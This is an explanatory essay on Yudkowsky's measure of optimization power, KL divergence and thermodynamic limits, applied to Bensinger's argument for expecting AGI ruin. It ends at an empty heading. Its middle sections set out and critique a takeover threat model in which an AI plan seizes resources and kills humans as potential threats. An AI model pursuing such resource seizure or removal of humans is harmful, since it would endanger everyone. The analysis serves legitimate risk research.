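# Optimization power as the narrowing of possible futures, and whether reaching a hard target must disturb everything else

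## What does it mean to measure an optimizer by how far it narrows the possible futures?

In AI safety research, an optimizer is any process that pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Chess programs, engineering firms and natural selection all qualify, so an optimizer doesn't need a mind. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring an optimizer's strength numerically, based on how likely an outcome at least as good as the one it reached would have been without it. The less likely that was, the stronger the optimizer. *Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, summarizes the idea as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space.

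An influential argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI starts from this view of optimization. According to the argument, an outcome that is hard to bring about occupies a tiny part of the possible futures, and most sequences of actions that reach it would also change a great deal that nobody asked to change.

Yudkowsky wanted a notion of strength that would avoid disputes over the word "intelligence". In *Optimization* (2008) he imagines an AI that breaks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity. Everyone would be dead even if the system were judged too mechanical to be really intelligent. On this view, the danger depends on how far the system can steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in its own preference ordering, and a system that steers weakly can do little good or harm.

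### Predicting the end without the steps

The motivating observation comes from *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. Predicting an outcome usually requires working through the steps that lead to it. An astronomer, for example, predicts where the planets will be in ten years by running a model forward through the time in between. The passenger needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

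Yudkowsky is a much weaker chess player than either Garry Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster, so if he had to guess the next move of either, he would name whatever move looked best to him. His guesses would be the same for both players. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects only his prediction of the outcome. He puts more probability on the game ending in one of the positions where Kasparov has won, without knowing which one.

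Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, pushes this further with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. On every turn an observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. An imaginary second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves by drawing at random from exactly those probabilities. Turn by turn, the observer expects the same thing from both players. But he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Even a surprising move means opposite things in the two games: from Deep Blue it probably means that the program found something the observer missed, and from RandomBlue it means that the dice landed on a bad move. (An observer with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play to its end, and the gap would vanish.)

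A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature of the room without being able to predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. In such cases, the actions vary with the circumstances to keep the result the same, so it makes sense to measure an optimizer's strength by the result rather than the actions.

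### The measure

The calculation starts with an outcome space, the set of all ways the world, or the part of it under study, could turn out. For a chess game, this might be the set of final positions. A baseline distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer did not act. The optimizer's preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better, without specifying how much better one is than another.

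Optimization power is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least this well. For an outcome *x*,

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where *p*(*y*) is the baseline probability of outcome *y*, and the sum runs over every outcome that ranks equal to *x* or above it. (If the outcomes form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.) The unit is the bit, and each further bit halves the baseline probability.

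In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky mostly treats the measure as counting, dividing the number of states that rank at least as high as the one observed by the number of all states. A month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he added a baseline by defining the measure as how surprising the event would be "conditional on the hypothesis that there were no optimization processes around". The two versions agree when all outcomes are equally likely without the optimizer. Otherwise, the result depends on how likely the outcome was under the baseline. For example, suppose a switch would be on 90% of the time if left alone. An optimizer that wants it on and gets it on has exerted about 0.15 bits, while one that wants it off and gets it off has exerted about 3.3.

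Suppose an optimizer reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a probability of 1/4, so the optimizer scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 3 bits, and reaching the worst would score 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

For a longer example, suppose that a room holds 20 switches, each of which would land on or off with equal chance, independently of the others. The optimizer wants all of them on, and gets it. The baseline probability is 1/2 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 1 in 1,048,576, and the power is 20 bits. Hence the rule of thumb in *Optimization* that 20 bits can hit a target of one in a million. (An exact million gives 19.9 bits, the figure in an old LessWrong wiki entry that *How to measure optimisation power* quotes.)

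The switches also show why logarithms are convenient. When two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2(pq) = -\log_2 p - \log_2 q$$

Turning on one fair switch takes 1 bit of optimization, so turning on 20 takes 20 bits if the switches are independent. If they were wired in pairs, with both switches in a pair always matching, there would be only ten free choices, and turning on all 20 would take 10 bits.

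The score depends on the baseline probability of getting any outcome at least as good as the one achieved. It is often misread as giving a high score to any improbable outcome. Suppose the optimizer prefers more switches on to fewer, and ends up with one particular pattern of ten on and ten off. Like every other exact pattern, that one had a baseline chance of about one in a million. But about 59% of all patterns have ten or more switches on, so the score is under 0.8 bits. With 19 on, the score would be about 15.6 bits, because only 21 patterns do at least that well.

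The same event can therefore score differently under different rankings. An outcome that one optimizer ranks second-best of eight is worth 2 bits to it, but only about 0.2 bits to an optimizer with the reverse ranking. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about what it calls steering, as when the chess program Stockfish moves games toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, and two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. To judge how well a system steers, one has to know where it is heading.

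If observers could choose a system's ranking after seeing the outcome, every outcome would look like successful optimization. Any string produced by 30 coin flips, for example, is one that some conceivable mind wanted. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* addresses this with a compression test. Describing a goal takes some bits, so it is worth supposing that an optimizer has that goal only if doing so saves more bits than that in describing what happens. "The mind wanted this exact string" saves nothing because it is as long as the string. "Deep Blue plays to win" is short and rules out most of the ways a game could end.

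Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence. Optimization power doesn't account for the resources a search uses, so a slow, wasteful search that finds a good answer scores the same as a quick one. He would measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which is why he can call evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. He also requires intelligence to work across domains. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. The argument from narrow targets uses the older sense, a total in bits.

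The measure also applies to plans. A plan here is a sequence of actions, including thoughts and text outputs, that pushes the world toward some end. Because a plan may turn out well or badly, ranking plans requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the probabilities of each plan's outcomes. A preference ordering alone is not enough. A plan can then be measured by the fraction of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high as its own.

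Yudkowsky grants that nobody can compute these quantities exactly outside small formal problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. He illustrates the measure with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce a vehicle of any sort, so the designers hit a tiny target even though better cars exist.

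### What the target leaves open

Success is often yes or no. The target is then the set of outcomes that count as success, and the power needed to hit it is minus the logarithm of its baseline probability. A target is small if it would be very unlikely to come about by itself, even if it contains an enormous number of different outcomes.

Suppose the passenger on the drive to the airport says, "Please get me to the airport by five." This sentence is the target specification, the description that fixes the target. In other settings, the specification could be a reward function or a written goal. The target is every possible afternoon on which the passenger is at the airport by five. These afternoons can differ in almost every other respect. The fuel left in the tank, the friend's plans for the evening and the washing on a line three streets away are all unconstrained variables, features of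 the world that the specification places no requirement on.

Some of them change because of the drive. The tank is emptier than it would have been, and the friend has lost an afternoon. Overwriting means changing an unconstrained variable from what it would have been had the optimizer not acted. The sky may be darker when the friend gets home than it was before the drive, but it would have darkened anyway, so the drive has not overwritten it. The drive has not overwritten the washing either, since it is as it would have been.

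The specification does not determine whether an unconstrained variable gets overwritten. A driver who ran every red light and forced other cars off the road would also deliver the passenger by five, and the optimization power, measured in bits, would be the same.

### Measuring the change to everything

Since optimization power depends only on how the outcome ranks, it can't register overwriting. That takes a quantity that compares the whole distribution of outcomes before and after. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *p* is the baseline distribution and *q* is the distribution once the optimizer acts, then

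$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The measure is the average logarithm of the factor by which each outcome's probability has changed, with each outcome weighted by its new probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Swapping *q* and *p* generally gives a different number.

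If eight outcomes are equally likely, moving all the probability onto one of them multiplies its probability by eight, so the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Spreading the probability evenly over two of them gives 2 bits. These figures are the same as in the earlier example, so the two measures are easy to confuse in cases this simple.

They come apart once the world holds something besides the target. Put five more fair switches in the room, on which the specification places no requirement. One optimizer turns on the 20 that matter and leaves the other five to chance. The KL divergence from the baseline is 20 bits. A second optimizer turns on the same 20 and, along the way, forces the remaining five into one particular pattern, for a divergence of 25 bits. Both have exerted 20 bits of optimization power. (The extra 5 bits are no measure of harm. They would be the same whether the five switches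 ran the hallway lights or a hospital's ventilators.)

The definition of optimization power leaves open which of these two a capable optimizer will resemble. Does reaching a small target change the rest of the world? If so, is the cause the target's smallness or something about how the optimizer reaches it?

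## Why would a plan that reaches a hard-to-attain state be dangerous in itself?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects powerful AI to disturb almost everything because of the plans it would follow. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a list of ten reasons for pessimism, he argues that the danger lies in the sequences of actions that push the world toward a sufficiently hard-to-reach state, rather than in something special about agents or self-awareness.

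He also talks about action sequences for a practical reason. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, he explains that people who picture the danger as a program tend to think of it as a lion, harmless as long as it stays in its cage. They may then hope to be safe by having the AI only recommend plans for humans to carry out. But if the sequence of actions is itself deadly, it doesn't matter much who performs it.

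### A random plan that works

Bensinger's example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain would, but at many times human speed. The target itself isn't sinister. In a follow-up post, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines careful AI developers running as emulations at 1,000 times the speed of careless ones, and thinks they could then watch for world-threatening projects fairly easily.

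Suppose someone drew a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that can be written in some formal language and would produce fast emulation. Bensinger expects that pressing a button to carry out that plan would, with very high probability, kill all humans, even though no mind chose the plan and the draw has no bias against people.

He doesn't number the steps of his reasoning. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

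1. Some outcomes are so hard to reach that very few sequences of actions lead to them. Inventing fast whole-brain emulation is one.
2. Succeeding at such a task usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things.
3. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats, almost regardless of its goal.
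4. Human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight that people need, are resources. Humans are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.
5. Therefore, the vast majority of plans that succeed at such a task would kill everyone.
6. Current methods are on track to produce AI whose plans resemble a random draw from the successful ones more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans.
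7. Therefore, an AI able to succeed at such a task would probably kill everyone.

The argument for expecting a successful plan to be lethal needs all three of its reasons. If the plan requires advanced capabilities, that shows only that it would bring harm within reach. A project that learned enough biology to copy a brain might also have learned enough to design a plague, but it would still need some cause to release one. Gaining resources or removing threats could be that cause, since both are useful to the plan. But the plan might draw its energy and materials from places where nobody lives, and might have nothing to fear from anyone. The argument therefore also needs the claim that humans are both usable material and possible opponents.

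Bensinger concedes that some successful plans are safe. He says a solution would be machinery that picks from a much narrower set of plans that are far less dangerous but still powerful enough to do something that matters. His claim is about proportions, so it helps to write it as a probability.

### Harm given success

Let *S* be the event that the task succeeds and *H* the event that everyone dies. Let *w*(π) be the probability of drawing the plan π. The claim is that the following number is close to 1:

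$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{\sum_\pi w(\pi)\, P(S \text{ and } H \mid \pi)}{\sum_\pi w(\pi)\, P(S \mid \pi)}$$

The share of successful plans that do harm is the chance that a random plan both succeeds and does harm, divided by the chance that it succeeds. The chance of success determines how many bits are needed to hit the target. The share that does harm could be high or low whether the target takes 20 bits or 2,000. Difficulty matters to the argument because harder tasks are supposed to require more capability and more resources, which is an extra claim about how the world works.

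This claim also differs from the one usually called instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) stated that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bensinger's thought experiment instead keeps the goal fixed and makes a claim about most of the plans that achieve it. Alex Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, called this version success-conditioned convergence and pointed out that nobody can say what most successful plans do without first choosing a distribution over them.

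A random draw from all possible plans must favor some over others, because there are infinitely many and no probability distribution can give each the same positive weight. Bensinger proposes weighting plans by length, which readers took to mean that shorter plans are more likely. The weighting can determine whether the draw will probably produce a lethal plan. Suppose that only one harmless plan works and takes 100 bits to write down, while 100 lethal plans work and take 110 bits each. If all 101 plans are equally likely, the chance of drawing a lethal one is 99%. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, each lethal plan is 1/1,024 as likely as the harmless one, and the chance of drawing a lethal one falls to about 9%. If the lethal plans instead take 100 bits each and the harmless one takes 110, the same weighting raises the chance to about 99.999%.

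One commenter on the LessWrong copy doubted that lethal plans would dominate, since a full plan for taking over the world could easily be more complicated than one that just gets the job done. The commenter also acknowledged a possible reply, that a plan to seize everything has a lot of slack, so many small variations on it would also work, and each adds to the total for lethal plans. Nobody knows how long the plans really are, or whether there are enough variations to make up for the extra length.

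Another commenter there accepted that a random short plan would end in disaster, but on the grounds that the shortest successful plans would probably be something like "run this strange program and do what it says", where the program is itself a very capable AI. The commenter found the argument close to circular, and thought that such unusual programs were a poor guide to how real AI would behave. Bensinger replied that this adds a step to how the plan kills people but doesn't change the conclusion. He is right that the conclusion could still be true. But if the plan works by starting up an AI that decides everything else, the danger depends on what that AI does and why, which are questions the thought experiment was meant to make unnecessary.

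The result also depends on how tightly the means of success are linked to harmful side effects. Let *R* be the event that a plan includes seizing resources and removing threats on a large scale. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a successful plan includes such steps are

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)}$$

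The premise that these steps make success likelier implies only that the last fraction is greater than 1. Suppose one plan in a million includes them, and they make success 1,000 times likelier. Only about one successful plan in 1,000 would then include them. To appear in most successful plans, steps this rare would have to make success more than a million times likelier, and rarer steps would have to help even more.

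For a really hard task, the factor might be that big. If a task were impossible without certain steps, every successful plan would include them, however rare they were to begin with. Inventing brain emulation, for example, seems to require laboratories and a great deal of computing power. But those are the resources of a large research program, and premise 3 is about gathering as much as possible. Most of what the argument has to establish is why a plan would go from the first to the second. Even a plan that gathered a great deal would kill everyone only if it took what people need to survive or treated them as a threat.

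The rule for choosing among working plans also matters. In the thought experiment, a plan that barely succeeds counts just as much as one that prepares for every setback. A planner that maximized its chance of success would be much more likely to favor gathering spare resources as insurance. The commenter who questioned the lengths suspected that Bensinger was assuming such a planner without saying so. A system that took the first good enough plan it found might choose quite differently.

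Each step of the argument therefore turns on a separate question:

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that are hard to reach are the dangerous ones | Does hitting a small target by itself disturb everything else? |
| Success takes capabilities that make other harm possible | Can a hard target be hit while the rest of the world is left alone? |
| Gathering resources and removing threats helps with almost any goal | Do most ways of reaching a hard target pass through gaining power? |
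| Humans are resources and potential threats | Do strong optimizers disturb only what competes for the resources they need? |
| AI plans are more like random successful plans than like human ones | Do an AI's plans resemble random successful plans? |

### The hunter-gatherer and the airliner

A commenter on Bensinger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum called this claim the weakest part of the case for AI catastrophe. The commenter argued that a hunter-gatherer asked to imagine commercial airlines or the microprocessor industry might wonder how anyone could bring together so much research, material and coordination without enslaving much of society and killing whoever got in the way. He might also expect the knowledge involved to create terrible new dangers. Yet people built both industries while the quality of life gradually rose, though the commenter noted that some dispute this.

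A commenter on the LessWrong copy similarly argues that humans have carried out a great many plans, and none has killed everyone so far. The people who built the first nuclear weapons checked beforehand that an explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

Bensinger answered that the hunter-gatherer could just as well have reasoned that fire and spears had only made life better, so wings should be fine too. More importantly, he thinks an analogy involving only humans can't settle much. Human projects are safe by human standards because the planners have human values, and people tend to assume without noticing that other optimizers would be safe for the same reasons. According to a footnote to the post, this applies to plans in general, and we feel comfortable with everyday plans because they are weak or because human brains came up with them.

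Another reader had instead argued that people hold back from destroying one another because they depend on one another, whereas an advanced AI wouldn't depend on us. Bensinger put more weight on values. The two explanations lead to different predictions about an AI that still needs people to run its power stations, because dependence would restrain it for a while whatever it valued.

His reply answers the airliner example but weakens the idea that the danger is "in the task itself". Bensinger says in the same exchange that humans could build whole-brain emulation in many different ways with good results. For the same task, then, *P*(*H* | *S*) is low when humans write the plans and high when they are drawn at random. So the danger depends on both the task and the source of the plans, and the argument relies heavily on the premise that AI plans would resemble the random draw.

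To find where they disagreed, Bensinger asked three questions. Would a sufficiently powerful AI that wanted only to make paperclips kill everyone if it had the opportunity? Would powerful non-human optimization of most other goals do the same? Is inventing fast brain emulation hard enough to count as powerful optimization, or might random ways of pursuing it be safe for some reason? He described the worry as being that powerful optimization behaves in practice like maximizing, which is dangerous if the objective leaves out what people value. This goes beyond the random-draw argument, because drawing a plan at random doesn't involve a maximizer.

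The response was that the argument doesn't show that the AI would have an opportunity to overpower humanity. A naked human dropped among wolves would do badly despite being far more intelligent, and an AI on a company's servers might be in a similar position. A second commenter on the forum objected that a planner looks for feasible and efficient plans, so it will get its resources some other way if it doubts that it can overpower humanity or expects the attempt to be inefficient. The thought experiment doesn't address either objection. A plan that would produce brain emulation must have considerable reach in the world, but it may not be able to defeat everyone who opposed it.

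*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* deals with opportunity explicitly. Bensinger wrote it in May 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a statement of the case with premises and a conclusion. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. Each of the first three premises describes what he expects by default, unless there are breakthroughs:

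1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival as an end.
2. They won't value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will soon scale them up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems of this kind will kill everyone.
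5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

This version has separate premises for values and opportunity. Bensinger also notes that the first premise needs more than ordinary instrumental convergence. It needs a catastrophic form, in which a wide variety of goals favor killing everyone when the chance arises. The strategy he describes is for a system to take a "sufficiently cheap and reliable way to kill all humans" if it sees one. That condition allows for a planner that expects to lose too much in a fight and so leaves people alone until it expects to lose less.

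## Does hitting a small target by itself disturb everything else?

In the earlier example, a room has 20 switches that the optimizer wants on and five that the specification doesn't mention. All the switches are independent, so even when the 20 are on, each of the other five is still as likely to be on as off.

The same holds for any target. Let *S* be the event that the optimizer succeeds, and let *R* be some fact about the rest of the world. If the two are independent under the baseline distribution, then

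$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{P(R \text{ and } S)}{P(S)} = \frac{P(R)\,P(S)}{P(S)} = P(R)$$

The probability of success cancels out, so it makes no difference whether hitting the target takes 20 bits of optimization or 20 trillion. We can conclude that success disturbs the rest of the world only if the rest is linked to the target or to the means of reaching it.

KL divergence leads to the same place. Let *p* be the baseline and *q* any distribution under which the optimizer always succeeds. Then

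$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log_2 P(S) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S))$$

The first term on the right is the optimization power the target requires. The second measures how far the optimizer moves the world beyond what success alone implies, and it can be small even when the first is large. In the room, it accounts for the 5-bit difference between the two optimizers, because one of them also forced the spare switches into a pattern.

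Independence is a weaker condition than leaving things alone. An optimizer that set each spare switch by a coin toss would change about half of them, yet their odds would be the same as before. So the equation proves only that an optimizer's success is no evidence of whether it disturbed the rest of the world.

When independence fails, the bit count does put a ceiling on the damage that comes with success itself. For any harmful event *H*,

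$$P(H \mid S) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}$$

because *H* and *S* can't happen together more often than *H* happens. Suppose a disaster has a baseline probability of one in a billion. A 10-bit target can raise that to about one in a million at most, a 20-bit target to about one in a thousand, and a 30-bit target all the way to certainty. Smaller targets therefore leave room for worse side effects, which may be part of why the argument from narrow targets sounds right. But a ceiling is only a limit, and an event may stay far below it. (Nor does it cover an optimizer that does extra damage along the way, like the one that forced the spare switches.)

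### A full drive and a ten-digit code

A one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits. If each bit would otherwise be equally likely to be 0 or 1, filling the drive with one chosen set of data takes 8 × 10¹² bits of optimization. People routinely do this over a cable in a couple of hours. Nothing bad happens as long as nobody needed the old data and the new data is harmless.

Suppose a keypad fires a nuclear weapon at a city when someone enters the right ten-digit code. A random code has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so hitting the target takes about 33 bits. The drive takes about 240 billion times as many.

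If the code is the only way to fire the weapon, the destruction of the city also has a baseline probability of one in ten billion on that attempt. Measured in bits, the destruction is no larger than hitting the code, however many buildings fall, because a single event destroys them all. It is exactly at the ceiling, since entering the right code makes it certain. The drive has a much higher ceiling, but its side effects stay near zero.

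The risk of harm depends on which methods successful optimizers use and how often each method causes harm. Filling a second drive in the same way as the first doubles the bits of optimization but hardly changes the methods or how often they cause harm. Having to build a chip factory first could change both.

A defender of the argument could reply that filling a drive takes little effort, so it isn't hard in the relevant sense, and that optimization power doesn't measure effort. That seems fair, but then the danger has to come from whatever makes a task laborious, such as the materials it uses up or the people whose cooperation it needs, and the smallness of the target doesn't explain it.

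### How little knowledge can unlock a large effect

The weapon's code is a small piece of knowledge with an enormous effect. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers another LessWrong user's question about how many bits of optimization a single bit of observation can unlock. According to dr s, there is no limit. If a world's rules compare the first part of an action with a password and, when the two match, copy the rest of the action into the target, the target can be as long as you like while the password stays short. Bank passwords and safe combinations work in much the same way.

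Real physical laws are reversible at the smallest scale, so a bit's old value can't simply be destroyed by copying another bit over it. To test whether locks are still possible under this restriction, dr s designed a toy world made of a string of bits, with rules that can run backward as well as forward. The simplest lock swaps two bits if two other bits match each other.

This lock takes three instructions when built from Fredkin gates, which swap two bits whenever a third is 1. It also uses up two "fuel" bits, one that starts at 0 and one that starts at 1. The fuel bits end up randomized when viewed on their own, although the world as a whole has lost no information. But if the world's basic gate has two control bits instead of one, the lock takes a single instruction and no fuel. The disorder a lock creates elsewhere therefore depends on the rules of the world as well as on what the lock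 does.

A commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* objected that whoever built the switch had already done most of the optimizing by narrowing the future to two paths. Pressing the switch only chooses between them, which is 1 bit. dr s replied that the lock in the post guards many doors, each with its own switch, so someone with the password can choose any combination. But dr s conceded much of the point. A password is useless to someone who doesn't know the rules, and writing out the rules in full takes more bits than they allow anyone to control. Regular rules can be compressed, which is why a thief doesn't need to know a bank's source code. dr s wrote that knowledge turns into optimization "only as long as the world is already set up to allow" it.

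In the weapon example, other people had already worked out the physics, built the bomb and wired it to the keypad, and the 33 bits don't measure any of that work.

The toy world also suggests that independence may not last. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the instructions is unknown to the optimizer, and that each of these might scramble a bit it relies on. In a world of *N* bits, the number of bits it can still rely on after *t* instructions is proportional to *e*^(−*ut*/*N*). If the world has a million bits and a tenth of the instructions are unknown, about 37% of the reliable bits remain after ten million instructions. Parts of the world that start out separate can become entangled, so one has to check independence case by case.

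### Where the entropy goes

Physics might guarantee that hitting a small target always disturbs something else. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy, or uncertainty, from the switch. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space.

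He describes optimization as moving entropy from variables one cares about into variables one doesn't. He adds that if preferences didn't divide the world this way, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization. Taken at face value, this is the kind of law the argument from narrow targets requires, one under which every success disturbs something the target left out.

Physicists describe a system as a point in phase space, whose coordinates give the position and momentum of every particle. If they don't know the exact state, they can describe the system as a region containing all the states it might be in. The laws of motion may stretch and fold this region over time, but they never change its volume. Two different starting states also can't merge into one.

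Suppose, then, that the switch is either off or on, and that its surroundings are in some state *e*. Forcing it on does the following:

- (off, *e*) becomes (on, *e*′)
- (on, *e*) becomes (on, *e*″)

*e*′ and *e*″ must differ, because otherwise two starting states would have merged. The surroundings therefore now hold a trace of how the switch was set before, and the uncertainty has moved from the switch to the surroundings. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) states the general rule that when a controller lowers a system's entropy without any information about the system, the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least as much.

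### The price of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out what this costs in heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 with equal chance has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting it to 0 brings that to zero, so the surroundings have to gain at least *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, this means absorbing at least

$$Q = kT \ln 2$$

of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. Writing a chosen value over an unknown one is the same operation as resetting it, as Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, point out.

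They tested the bound on a silica bead about two thousandths of a millimeter across, held in water by a laser that flickered between two spots. The bead counted as a 0 in the left spot and a 1 in the right. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the spots, moved the cell of water so that drag pushed the bead to the left wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and averaged it over a few hundred runs for each setting. As they slowed the erasure, the average approached Landauer's value.

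The bead ended up on the left in at most about 95% of runs, because it could slip back while the barrier was rising. The bound for an erasure that succeeds 95% of the time is lower, about 0.49 *kT* rather than 0.69 *kT*. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem with a higher barrier. They photographed a smaller particle every hundredth of a second and used voltages, instead of a laser trap, to push it as a real pair of wells would have. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure, they found that it took 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of work, against a predicted 0.69 *kT*.

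They also ran a control in which they moved the barrier in a similar way but didn't push the particle to either side. The particle could end up in either well, so no information was lost, and the work required fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*. The energy is therefore needed to turn two possibilities into one rather than to move things around.

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test on tiny magnets, a system closer to a hard drive. Erasing a bit took an amount of energy consistent with the bound, within two standard deviations of the experimental error. Some operations on a bit take less. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasure took less than *kT* ln 2 of energy on average because the two states occupied different volumes of phase space. *Physical Foundations of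 Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a test in which moving electric charge without erasing known information released much less than *kT* ln 2.

For the drive, then, the minimum heat is

$$8 \times 10^{12} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-8} \text{ joules}$$

This would warm a gram of water by about five billionths of a degree. Heating a liter of water from room temperature to boiling takes about 15 trillion times the minimum for one such drive. Real machines use far more than the minimum. An actual drive that drew 5 watts for two hours would use 36,000 joules, more than a trillion times as much. In 2014, according to Jun and colleagues, the most energy-efficient switching operations in computing still took about 1,000 *kT*.

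Physics does require some disturbance, but far too little to carry the argument. It also ranks the two examples the wrong way round, since the minimum for the weapon's code is 240 billion times smaller than for the drive. (Waste heat could matter for industry on a planetary scale, where it would come mostly from the energy used rather than from the number of bits in the target.)

The minimum heat depends on how much uncertainty the optimizer removes, which can differ from its optimization power. Suppose a switch would be on in only about one case in a million without an optimizer, and the optimizer turns it on. That takes 20 bits of optimization. But the switch was almost certain to be off, so its entropy was only about 0.00002 bits, and the optimizer has to export only that much. The two quantities are equal for the drive only because every pattern was equally likely.

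Because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny disturbances can grow, and the heat from a drive could eventually change which days it rains in another country. In the strict sense, that would be overwriting on a huge scale. But a sneeze could have the same effect, and there is no reason to think that either makes harmful weather more likely. If this is what it means to disturb everything, then every action does it, however weak the optimizer, and it is no reason for alarm.

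### What a controller has to learn

So far, the optimizer has acted blindly, forcing each bit into place whatever its earlier value. Engineers call this open-loop control, and a hand brake is an example. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and then decides what to do. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much the measurement can help:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

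Here Δ*H* is the entropy that the controller removes from the system, and the first term on the right is the most that any single blind action could remove from any starting distribution. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's initial state *X* and the controller's state *C*, or how many bits the controller has learned about the system. With each bit it learns, the controller can remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

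Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the bound in a few steps. Once the controller has its measurement, it acts like an open-loop controller facing a smaller uncertainty, *H*(*X* | *C*). Its action can lower this by at most the open-loop maximum. Ignoring the measurement afterward cannot reduce an observer's uncertainty about the final state, so the final entropy is at least *H*(*X* | *C*) minus that maximum. Subtracting this from the initial entropy *H*(*X*) gives the bound, because *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *C*) is the mutual information.

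Their simplest example is a controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone. If the bit is random, flipping it blindly does not reduce the uncertainty. If the controller looks first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller learns only about 0.53 bits and can remove at most that much entropy.

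The same method would fill the drive. A controller could read the old contents, keep a record of them, and flip only the bits that differ from the new contents. No information would be lost, so Landauer's bound would require no heat until someone erased the record. In principle, the unavoidable side effect of hitting this 8-trillion-bit target is a second drive with the old contents on it.

The theorem doesn't contradict dr s's claim that a short password unlocks control over any number of bits, because the two measure different things. The theorem limits how much uncertainty about a system's state a controller removes, while dr s counts how much the final state depends on the optimizer's goal. If a vault's contents are in a known order, there is no uncertainty to remove, yet a person with the combination can rearrange them in any way.

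The theorem covers one round of measuring and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several rounds "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the corresponding limit. A plan to invent something would involve an enormous number of rounds. In any case, the bound concerns what a controller has to learn about the thing it controls, and sets no minimum for the controller's effects on anything else. Touchette and Lloyd note that the bound doesn't rely on physical principles.

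### Optimization as a kind of work

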